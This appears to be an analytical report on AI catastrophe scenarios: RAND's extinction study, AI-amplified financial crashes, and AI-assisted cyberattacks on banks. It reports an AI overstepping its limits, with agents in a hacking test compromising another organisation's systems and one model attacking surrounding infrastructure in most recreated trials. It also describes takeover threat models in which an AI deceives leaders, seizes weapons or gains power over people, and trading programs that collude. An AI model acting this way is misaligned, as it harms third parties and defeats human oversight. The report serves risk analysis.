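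AI cannot supply the aircraft or material needed for solar geoengineering. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take very roughly 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, or more than 1,800 flights a day if each carried 15 tonnes. Few existing aircraft can carry heavy loads to the stratosphere, so a state would have to build most of the fleet. Satellites and ground instruments would detect the sulphate droplets this produces, and other governments would have years to object, negotiate or interfere.

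### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Deliberately heating the planet is one of three cases in RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American, Vermeer says he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They assessed only whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try, and did not count a collapse that left survivors. Vermeer describes the cases as analysis, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls them simulations.

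The researchers considered three ways AI could contribute to nuclear war. A government might use AI in its launch decisions, or an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or take control of weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Even explosions over the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all of the world's farmland.

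They could not rule out extinction from engineered diseases. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find and kill the survivors. It would need robots or human helpers to do this, and the power stations and data centres it depended on would probably fail as their workers died.

In the geoengineering case, an AI would secretly organise the manufacture of gases that trap far more heat than CO2 and remain in the air for centuries or longer. The RAND team concluded that enough of these gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, which could disprove its hypothesis. But the team was unsure how AI would be instrumental in this.

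The amount of gas required, which Vermeer puts at a few hundred million tonnes, is a strong objection to this scenario. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The increase took several years to discover, so a secret producer would have some time, but this plan would need more than ten thousand times as much gas. It would also need factories, raw materials and a large workforce that didn't question the gas's purpose.

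According to RAND, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of the three cases:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to, but that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The team also considered combinations of scenarios, such as a disease followed by nuclear strikes on the survivors, which would make extinction easier. Vermeer opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better disease surveillance and research on AI safety.

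### Would an AI have to kill everyone?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objects that a very capable AI would not have to use only three methods that humans thought of. It also argues that conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly one per 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

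The example is weaker than it looks because the low number of deaths is a poor measure of the force behind the surrender. Germany had already invaded with a much stronger army and was threatening to bomb other cities. An AI would need comparable power over soldiers, police or machines. The Observatory suggests that an AI could gain this power by manipulating public opinion, or by stealing money and hiring people, but concedes that this is speculative. The experiments on persuasion give only limited support for this, because getting someone to agree briefly with a policy is far easier than getting them to obey for years.

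The objection exposes a gap in RAND's reasoning. An AI that already ruled would have less need to hide, and people could maintain its machines until it no longer needed them, so two of the four requirements would become easier to meet. RAND's failure to find a conclusive route among three methods is also weak evidence about other methods. Still, the critics do not describe a way for an AI to take power that could be tested as RAND tested its three cases, and they give no reason to think such a takeover is likely by 2031.

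As with nuclear war, ruling out extinction does not rule out a global catastrophe. The disease that left 800,000 survivors would have killed more than 8 billion people. But smaller plans to secretly heat the planet would face the same obstacles. Even 1 percent of the gas in RAND's scenario would be well over a hundred times the yearly increase that scientists detected in 2018.

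## Financial crisis from similar trading models and AI debt

A financial crisis can spread around the world in days. AI could help to cause one if many firms traded on similar models and all sold at once, turning a small fall in prices into a crash. It could also contribute to a crisis if investors never earn back the enormous sums they have put into chips and data centres. The two dangers can combine, because a bad profit report from a large AI company would reach every trading program at the same moment.

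### How selling feeds on itself

Many investment funds buy shares partly with borrowed money, and the lender holds the shares as collateral. If the shares lose value, the lender demands more collateral. A fund with no spare cash then has to sell shares to repay part of the loan, which pushes the price down further.

Imagine a group of funds that use the same model and together own $100 billion of shares. They paid for these with $80 billion of loans and $20 billion of their own money. Their lenders insist that the funds' own money stays at or above 20 percent of the value of the shares. Bad news then lowers prices by 5 percent. The shares are now worth $95 billion, the debt is still $80 billion, and the funds' own money has shrunk to $15 billion. That is enough to support only $75 billion of shares:

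15 / 0.20 = 75

The funds therefore have to sell $20 billion of shares. The effect on the price, which starts at 100 in the table, depends on who is willing to buy. Each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.1 percent in the deep market and 0.4 percent in the thin market. The drop is larger in the thin market because the firms that would normally buy use the same model and want to sell too.

| Stage | Sales, deep market | Price, deep market | Sales, thin market | Price, thin market |
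|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | none | 95.0 | none | 95.0 |
| First forced sale | $20 billion | 93.1 | $20 billion | 87.4 |
| Second forced sale | $6 billion | 92.5 | $24 billion | 79.0 |
| Third forced sale | $1.6 billion | 92.4 | $17 billion | 73.5 |
| All later sales | $0.6 billion | 92.3 | $8 billion | 71.1 |

In the deep market, forced selling turns a 5 percent fall into one of just under 8 percent. In the thin market, the price falls by 29 percent and the funds lose about 87 percent of their own money. If the funds had borrowed only half the value of their shares, and their lenders had continued to allow that much, the same bad news would have forced them to sell $5 billion worth of shares at first instead of $20 billion.

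Real markets are less mechanical. Investors without debts may buy once shares look cheap, which would stop the fall earlier, but frightened lenders may demand more collateral.

Something similar happened before today's AI. In August 2007, several funds that used statistical models to choose American shares lost large sums within a few days, although the main share indexes moved much less. The usual explanation is that one fund sold its holdings quickly and hurt the others, which owned many of the same shares. Prices partly recovered on the fourth or fifth day, once the selling eased.

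### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The flash crash, the best-known crash involving automated trading, lasted about half an hour. American shares were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm in New York, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

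According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, that rule backfired. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

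Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the futures fell by more than 5 percent. Standing orders to buy them had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price began to rise.

Many individual shares took longer to recover. Trading firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved too far, so at 2:45 pm many firms stopped trading at once. That left only placeholder orders at absurd prices, which nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at least 60 percent away from the prices of a few minutes earlier. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3:00 pm,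 and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

The crash reversed because nothing had happened to the companies. The five-second halt gave investors time to check this and find that they could buy sound businesses cheaply. The fall was also too short for lenders to demand collateral from many funds, so it did not set off the repeated forced sales in the example above. A trading halt alone would not reverse a fall caused by real losses.

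Experts still argue about the cause. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader based near London with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he planned to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. The programs involved followed fairly simple rules and were not AI in the modern sense. The crash is good evidence that fast programs can leave a market with few buyers within minutes, but weaker evidence about how programs that learn would behave.

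### Would AI traders all run at once?

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have argued that AI could make markets calmer on ordinary days but crises more severe. When a shock arrives, a firm can hold its investments, buy more, or sell before others do. If the shock is small, a good AI system buys while prices are low, which steadies them. If a crisis looks likely, the firm that sells first loses least, and every good system will quickly reach this conclusion. A run that once took days or weeks could then take minutes or hours. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a policy note based on a 2025 report by Cecchetti and colleagues for the European Systemic Risk Board, cites this work in its account of how AI could worsen known sources of systemic risk.

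If Danielsson and Uthemann are right, a long record of calm trading would offer little reassurance. Developers also have few financial crises to train their systems on, and each one was different.

The argument depends heavily on how similar the trading models are. Suppose each of ten firms has a 5 percent chance of getting a mistaken signal to sell on a given day. If their models fail independently, the chance that at least half of the firms sell together is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten use the same model and data, the chance is 1 in 20.

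In simulations, the type of AI has mattered a lot. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared large language models with Q-learning programs, which try different actions and learn from the rewards. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to behaviour resembling a bank run, where people withdraw money because they expect others to. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict. Variety makes it less likely that everyone will sell together, but it also makes it harder for a central bank to predict how firms will react.

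Trading programs can also learn to cooperate without anyone telling them to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put Q-learning traders into a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, yet they learned to trade less aggressively against each other and earned more than competing traders should. In some markets, they did this by punishing a rival that stopped cooperating. In others, they had all learned the same bias against aggressive trading after a few bad results. The study is about excess profits rather than crashes, but it found that collusion made the market less liquid, so trades moved the price more, as in the thin market in the table.

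The most reassuring evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They gave language models a task that earlier researchers had given to people, including finance professionals. In the task, traders take turns buying or selling an asset whose true value nobody knows. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and receives a private clue that is usually right. People sometimes ignore their own clue and follow the crowd, which is called herding. The language models mostly relied on their own clue and herded less than people had.

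Hansen and Lee also found that when the models were explicitly told to maximise profit, they followed others in situations where herding was the best strategy. A trading firm would probably give its models a similar instruction.

The experiment also doesn't test the danger that worries Danielsson and Uthemann most, that firms will all sell at once without copying one another. This can happen when firms feed the same information into the same model, and trading firms often read the same news and buy the same data. In the experiment, each model received its own clue, so it had independent information to rely on. In February 2026, for instance, shares fell after an essay about AI and job losses circulated among investors, and any program reading the news would have received that same signal. An experiment with shared clues would test this danger better.

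### How much of finance uses AI

A European Central Bank (ECB) study published in November 2026 found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and managing portfolios, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Across the EU economy, about 20 percent of enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, around 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. Adoption is higher in finance. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 81 percent of financial firms were adopting AI at some level.

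These figures do not measure how many firms would sell together. A bank that uses a chatbot to summarise documents counts as an adopter, but the chatbot cannot start a fire sale. The ECB's researchers also warn that surveys define AI use differently and question different groups, so their results are not directly comparable, and they call for better data. Nobody outside the firms knows what share of trades depends on the same few models.

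The ECB is more worried about firms' reliance on the same small group of AI and cloud providers. A fault at one provider could affect firms that use AI for different tasks. It might stop one bank from assessing borrowers and another from screening payments, while an asset manager loses the tool that values its holdings. Providers can also cut firms off. Raconteur reports that British banks had only restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, a restriction the government's AI adviser called a wake-up call.

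AI's role in finance is also changing from giving advice to doing the work. The ECB study cites Anthropic data showing that Claude.ai users handed over whole tasks in 39 percent of task-related conversations in August 2025, up from 27 percent that January. The data cover all kinds of work, not just finance. But if traders make the same change, fewer people will be able to notice when a sell signal is mistaken.

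A crash caused mainly by similar AI trading models is possible before 2031, but the evidence for it is mostly theory and simulation. AI is more likely to speed up a crash that starts for another reason. One possible reason is already visible in the AI industry's own finances.

### The money behind the data centres

Large technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of their profits, but their borrowing has grown quickly. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Federal Reserve's latest figures, published in November. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023. This made up about 31 percent of borrowing by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion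 of publicly traded debt of this kind is outstanding. It cannot measure the total because private funds also make loans that nobody has to disclose.

Other commitments do not appear as debt on company balance sheets. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have about $800 billion of ordinary debt, but they have also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started yet and made more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. These include "take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige the buyer to pay even if it no longer needs what it ordered.

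In 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build a data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the venture, which borrowed most of the money by selling bonds. Meta's lease on the site initially runs for only four years, but Meta promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves early and the site has fallen in value. Investors bought the bonds because of that promise, even though Meta did not issue them itself.

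The $3 trillion of promises mainly shows that a slump could cost these seven companies much more than their published debt suggests. It is not a forecast of losses, because it adds up payments over many years without discounting the later ones and includes guarantees that cost nothing unless something goes wrong. Adding it to the debt would also count some projects twice, because developers borrow against the same leases.

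Suppliers and customers in the AI industry also finance each other. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although none of that money came from people who use AI. It also owns a stake in a company whose value depends partly on having the chips. The ECB warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such circular financing makes real demand hard to judge.

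Some chipmakers also guarantee the resale value of their chips so that customers can borrow against them, as EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains. If demand for AI falls, the chipmaker sells fewer chips, its stakes in customers lose value, and it has to pay out on the guarantees, all at the same time. But circular financing can also protect the wider system. 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, a Hong Kong news report on the Fed's findings, notes that very profitable companies may absorb losses that would otherwise fall on weaker lenders.

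### If AI profits disappoint

Investors could lose money on AI even if the technology works. The price of AI services may fall so quickly that AI companies earn little even from heavy use, or cheaper chips may make existing data centres uncompetitive. An AI company with weak revenue would find it harder to raise money. It would order less computing power, and the cloud companies that serve it would order fewer chips. Share prices would fall across the industry, probably before most of the orders did, because investors try to anticipate bad news.

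The next losses would come from debt. A developer that built a data centre for a failed AI company would have to find another tenant, perhaps at half the rent, while still owing the same interest. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold much of the riskier debt. Private credit funds lend investors' money directly to companies, without using a bank or a public market. The loans may last for years, but some funds let investors withdraw money every few months. If too many investors want their money back, the fund can limit withdrawals, which prevents a fire sale but leaves investors short of cash, so they may have to sell other assets.

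Life insurers promise to pay policyholders over decades, so they are less exposed to a sudden rush of withdrawals. But an insurer can still weaken if a large bond loses most of its value, and it then has to hold safer investments. As a result, companies unrelated to AI may pay more to borrow.

Households would feel the losses through their savings and jobs. Gita Gopinath, a former second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dotcom bust could cost American households over $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She thought lower consumer spending could cut US economic growth by about 2 percentage points. A fall in AI investment would add to the damage. The Hong Kong report says this investment has strongly supported American growth in 2026, and many builders, electricians and equipment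 makers depend on it.

Even so, that is far less severe than the Depression. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If American output fell by as much as 10 percent and other countries' output held steady, world output would fall by about 2.5 percent, compared with roughly 8 percent between 1929 and 1932. An AI bust would have to do severe damage in many countries at once to match the Depression's decline.

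### The fall of autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent to 24,315. The Next Web reported that this was about 12 percent below its October record. According to Reuters, investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, none of which involves trading models. Shares in chipmakers did worse than the market, and one index of them lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187.

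Central banks were worried before the worst of it. In a survey for the Fed in September and October, 20 of 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms (87 percent) named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. With so few respondents, the survey is better evidence of what a small group thought than of the risk itself. Some of them were worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks rather than share prices.

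At the Fed's meeting on 27 and 28 October, almost all officials raised the risk of disappointing returns on AI investment, and most pointed to fast-growing debt with complex, opaque financing, according to 中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), a Chinese report on the minutes. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in November that in a sell-off "it is hard to know where risk resides", a problem banks also faced in 2008. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, said its staff had begun modelling AI scenarios that range from a growth boom to a disappointment.

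The ECB made a similar assessment in November. It said the share prices of AI companies depended on very ambitious profits. It also warned of an "abrupt market repricing" if investors change their minds about AI (Xinhua, *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics*, 2026). It did not think European banks had much direct exposure, but it was concerned that losses at investment funds and other lenders could reach the banks that do business with them.

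These are warnings about what could happen, and central banks are supposed to issue them. By early December the fall in share prices had been painful but orderly. A 12 percent drop from a record is common, and it is little evidence of whether the private loans behind the data centres are sound, because most of those loans have no daily price.

### Compared with 2000 and 2008

The dotcom boom of the late 1990s looks most like the present AI boom. Investors paid high prices for internet companies with small profits, while telecommunications companies borrowed to lay far more cable than anyone needed at the time. From March 2000 to October 2002, the Nasdaq fell by 78 percent. Several large telecom companies went bankrupt, but the American recession of 2001 was mild and lasted only eight months. Most of the losses fell on shareholders, who did not owe the money to anyone.

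In 2008 the losses hit banks and other firms that had borrowed heavily. Lehman Brothers had roughly $30 of assets for every dollar of its own money, so a fall of little more than 3 percent in their value was enough to make it insolvent. Many of these firms also had to renew their loans every day or every few weeks, and lenders could refuse. American share prices overall fell less than the Nasdaq had in the dotcom bust, but the economic damage was far worse.

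| | 2000 | 2008 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investors had overvalued, or may have | Internet and telecom companies | Homes and mortgage debt | AI companies, chips and data centres |
| Main borrowers | Telecom companies | Households, banks and investment banks | Technology companies, data-centre developers and hedge funds |
| Who took or would take the losses | Shareholders and telecom lenders | Banks and households | Shareholders, private lenders, insurers and, less directly, banks |
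| Bank capital | Adequate | Thin | Near record levels |

The AI boom is more dangerous than the dotcom boom in some ways. It depends increasingly on debt, much of which is hard for outsiders to see. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarises the Fed's finding that investment may soon grow faster than it did in the telecom boom. It also reports that borrowing by hedge funds, which make large bets for wealthy investors, often with borrowed money, is at its highest level since the data began in 2013. An AI chip may be out of date within a few years, whereas old telecom cables kept their value quite well because later companies could use them for decades.

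In other respects, the danger is smaller than in 2008. The biggest technology companies still earn large profits, and American households owe less than usual relative to the size of the economy. Banks are also much stronger because they have more capital, which is the money that shareholders stand to lose before depositors or lenders do. In early 2009, the largest American banks had high-quality capital worth about 5.5 percent of their assets, with safer assets counting for less. That ratio has since more than doubled.

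The largest American banks still have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit and related utilities, according to the Fed. Losing 30 percent of that would cost them about $300 billion. This would be an extremely bad result, since the total includes loans to some of the world's richest companies. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks survived hypothetical losses of about $550 billion, with their capital ratio falling from 13.4 to 11.6 percent. The AI losses might come on top of many of those, because a severe recession would also cause defaults on mortgages and credit cards. The banks would probably survive both, but they might lend much less for years.

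European banks look less exposed. The ECB estimated in May that banks would lose at most 1.3 percent of their capital on loans to private credit funds, partly because they are among the first lenders to be repaid, according to Asia Business Daily's *ECB*.

### Trading halts and emergency loans

Authorities have two main tools for stopping a fall in prices from causing further falls. Exchanges can pause trading, and central banks can provide money to firms that would otherwise have to sell.

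After the flash crash, American regulators tightened the rules for pausing trading, known as circuit breakers. The crash had been too small to trigger the old ones. All share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent, it stops until the next day. Separate rules pause individual shares that move too far within five minutes. The market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States.

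A halt helps most when a price is wrong, because it gives people time to check the news, find cash and switch off a faulty program. It can also deepen a fall if traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators then suspended it. Halts also cover only organised exchanges. Private loans don't trade on one, and a lender can still demand collateral while the share market is shut.

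Central banks can lend to a firm that owns sound assets but cannot sell them quickly at a fair price. In the fire-sale example, a loan of $20 billion to the funds' lenders might let those lenders wait, preventing the first forced sale. A central bank can also buy assets directly. In September 2022, a sudden fall in the price of British government bonds forced pension funds to find more collateral. They sold bonds to raise the cash, which pushed prices down again. To stop the spiral, the Bank of England said it would buy bonds for a limited time. It spent about £19 billion, a small part of what it had offered.

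Emergency lending by central banks works much better for a shortage of cash than for real losses. If a data centre can earn only half the rent that its owner expected, cheap loans can delay the owner's bankruptcy but won't bring in more tenants. Central banks also lend most easily to banks, while much of the risky AI debt is held outside them. The Fed can lend to other kinds of firm in an emergency, but only with the Treasury's approval.

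A crisis that unfolded in minutes would also be too fast for central bankers, who took days to design some of their rescues in 2008 and 2020. Danielsson and Uthemann propose emergency lending that starts automatically when certain conditions are met. They also want authorities to have their own AI systems, which could test in advance how private ones would react. But automatic lending gives firms less reason to be careful, because they can count on a rescue.

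### From a crash to a global collapse

For an AI crash to become a global catastrophe, several of these protections would have to fail together, and the losses would have to hit firms that rely on short-term loans and that many others depend on. Hedge funds are the most obvious candidates, because they owe money to large banks and hold a lot of government bonds as well as shares. If they had to sell both, the fall in prices could spread from AI companies' shares to the bonds that banks and pension funds treat as their safest assets.

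Banks would then have to lose so much money, or fear each other's losses so badly, that they stopped lending to healthy companies in many countries. Banks' current capital makes this unlikely, but 东方财富网's *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (2026), another report on the Fed's October meeting, says the financial system may now amplify shocks slightly more than usual. The main weaknesses it mentions are high asset prices and hedge fund borrowing, while the finances of banks and households provide protection.

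Central banks and governments would also have to respond badly. Inflation and high borrowing costs limit their options. The Fed raised interest rates in September 2026 to fight inflation, and in October almost all of its officials expected to raise them further. Xinhua reports that interest rates on long-term government debt are at their highest in two decades, which makes a large rescue more expensive. But a crash would itself reduce inflation by cutting spending, and central banks can support a market without cutting interest rates, as the Bank of England did in 2022. Politics is more likely to stop them from acting. Voters may object to rescuing technology billionaires, and governments on bad terms may not coordinate as they did in 2009.

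Even a failure on that scale would produce something like the Depression, which would be on the borderline of a global catastrophe. The damage would go further only if the slump lasted long enough to bring down governments or interrupt food supplies, perhaps in poor countries that could no longer borrow to pay for imports. Every stage of this is possible, but the later ones depend much more on political decisions than on AI. Before 2031, a severe but recoverable crisis is far more plausible than a lasting collapse. The rescue would be much harder if payment systems stopped working at the same time, because firms could not receive emergency loans from the central bank.

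## AI-assisted cyberattacks on banks, payments and power grids

Hackers who stopped payments during a market crash would also block the central bank's rescue. Until recently, only a few states and criminal groups had the skill to attempt this. AI models can now do much of the technical work, although breaking into one company is far easier than disabling a financial system.

### What AI models can break into

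A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into access or control. Finding zero-days and writing exploits used to take specialists weeks or months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by letting them attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about a third of it on average, according to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) report *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation.

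That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models have solved the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same help.

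In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its top cybersecurity rating, "Critical", which no earlier model had received. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports less alarming results from an outside test. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none in the most difficult group and had no success against fully hardened targets. The results may differ because OpenAI's own experts led its assessments and chose different targets.

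Real banks also have staff who watch for intruders. As of July, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there overstates what a model could do against a real bank.

AI could also cause harm by accident. During what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents taking a hacking test compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. It later recreated the situation and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, partly because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

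### How soon anyone can download the same abilities

A company can monitor its own model and ban users who misuse it. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run a private copy and remove the safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best downloadable models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap at six to seven months.

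If that gap holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra by about spring 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether downloadable models will repeat the big jumps of 2026.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimates that a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 in computing on Mythos Preview but as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. AISI puts the cost of a run of similar length at about $46 for one Chinese model and $1.19 for another.

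Suppose that a cheap model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into any given bank, and that a criminal tries 300 banks at $100 each. For $30,000, the chance of getting into at least one is about 95 percent:

P(at least one break-in) = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

On average, though, the criminal gets into only three of the 300 banks. Cheap attacks on separate banks will probably cause many more thefts and outages, but a financial system can survive the loss of three banks. To hit most of the 300 at once, an attacker needs to compromise something they share.

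### From one supplier to the whole system

Banks share cloud companies, security programs and free software components, as well as AI providers. A flaw in any of these could let an intruder into many banks. AI makes such flaws cheaper to find, and it also shortens the time banks have to close them. When a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find out what was wrong and then attack anyone who has not installed it:

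exposed time = time to install the fix − time to build an exploit

Suppose a bank needs 14 days to test and install a fix. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the bank will be protected in time, but if they need one day, they have 13 days to use it. The ESRB says that the newest models have cut the time needed to build an exploit from weeks to hours. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per exploit.

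An intruder who wants to disrupt many banks at once has to stay hidden until all the attacks are ready. AI has improved much less at evading detection. On Irregular's tests of this skill, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The intruder could then shut down payments or alter records. Staff would notice a shutdown at once and could start restoring service. Altered balances could do more damage, because a bank that does not know when the changes began cannot tell which of its backups are accurate. But every transfer between banks also appears in the other bank's records, and many American banks store an isolated copy of their account data every night. Falsifying enough of these records to ruin trust in all of them would take detailed knowledge of many different systems. Public tests provide little evidence about whether AI can do this.

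Customers who cannot pay or see their balances may start to withdraw money, including from banks that are working normally. Attackers can easily use AI to frighten more customers with fake messages. In the worst of the ESRB's three scenarios, a state disables payment and settlement systems, spreads disinformation at the same time, and leaks its AI model so that criminals join in. The ESRB gives no probability for this scenario and presents it only as an illustration.

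AI can help with recovery by searching for the intruder's changes and suggesting repairs. The slow part is usually making sure every machine is clean before reconnecting it, particularly if the attackers are still trying to get back in.

### Why earlier disruptions stayed contained

Several past failures went through part of this sequence:

| Event | What stopped | How long it lasted | What limited the damage |
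|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya attack, 2017, spread through Ukrainian accounting software | Computers at many companies, including the shipping firm Maersk | About ten days for Maersk to rebuild its core network | Most firms did not use the software; Maersk found one intact copy of crucial data |
| Fault in the euro area's main payment system, 2020 | Large payments between banks | Nearly 11 hours | Banks made the delayed payments once it was running again |
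| Attack on Change Healthcare, 2024 | Many payments to American hospitals and doctors | Weeks, and longer for some services | Its owner and the government advanced money |
| Faulty CrowdStrike security update, 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to days for most | CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes |
| Attack on C-Edge, an Indian banking supplier, 2024 | Payments at nearly 300 small banks | About a day | The national payment operator disconnected the supplier |

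In each case, a large part of the system used different software or could work without the broken part, and someone could supply cash until it was repaired. In 1985, for example, a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to pass on government bonds it had bought for others. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight.

These events are only partly reassuring about a deliberate attack. CrowdStrike's engineers wanted to stop the damage their update was causing, whereas an enemy would probably attack the backup systems and strike again during repairs. People have also caught attackers through mistakes that AI makes less likely. In 2016 hackers sent forged orders to move nearly $1 billion from the Bangladeshi central bank's account in New York. They got away with $81 million, but a bank queried one payment because of a misspelt name, which a language model would have spelt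 correctly.

### Why the ECB thinks attackers may gain an advantage

On 16 November the ECB published *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the paper argues that cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders must pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how to use them and wait longer for decisions. Aldasoro and colleagues point to a more basic disadvantage for defenders, who have to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in.

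Access to the best models is also unequal. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations. Within four months, Chinese models matched it on simpler cybersecurity tests, though only the most advanced models could pass harder ones. Many of the Chinese models are cheap and downloadable, so criminals can use them freely. The ESRB reported in July that European institutions had received access late and then lost it when Anthropic cited US export controls. A small European bank could therefore face attackers with better tools than its own.

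The ECB's figures on actual attacks are weaker evidence than its reasoning. They come from a database of publicly reported incidents that are political or involve critical infrastructure. The database leaves out many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Its rules for inclusion also became broader in 2023, which may explain part of the later rise.

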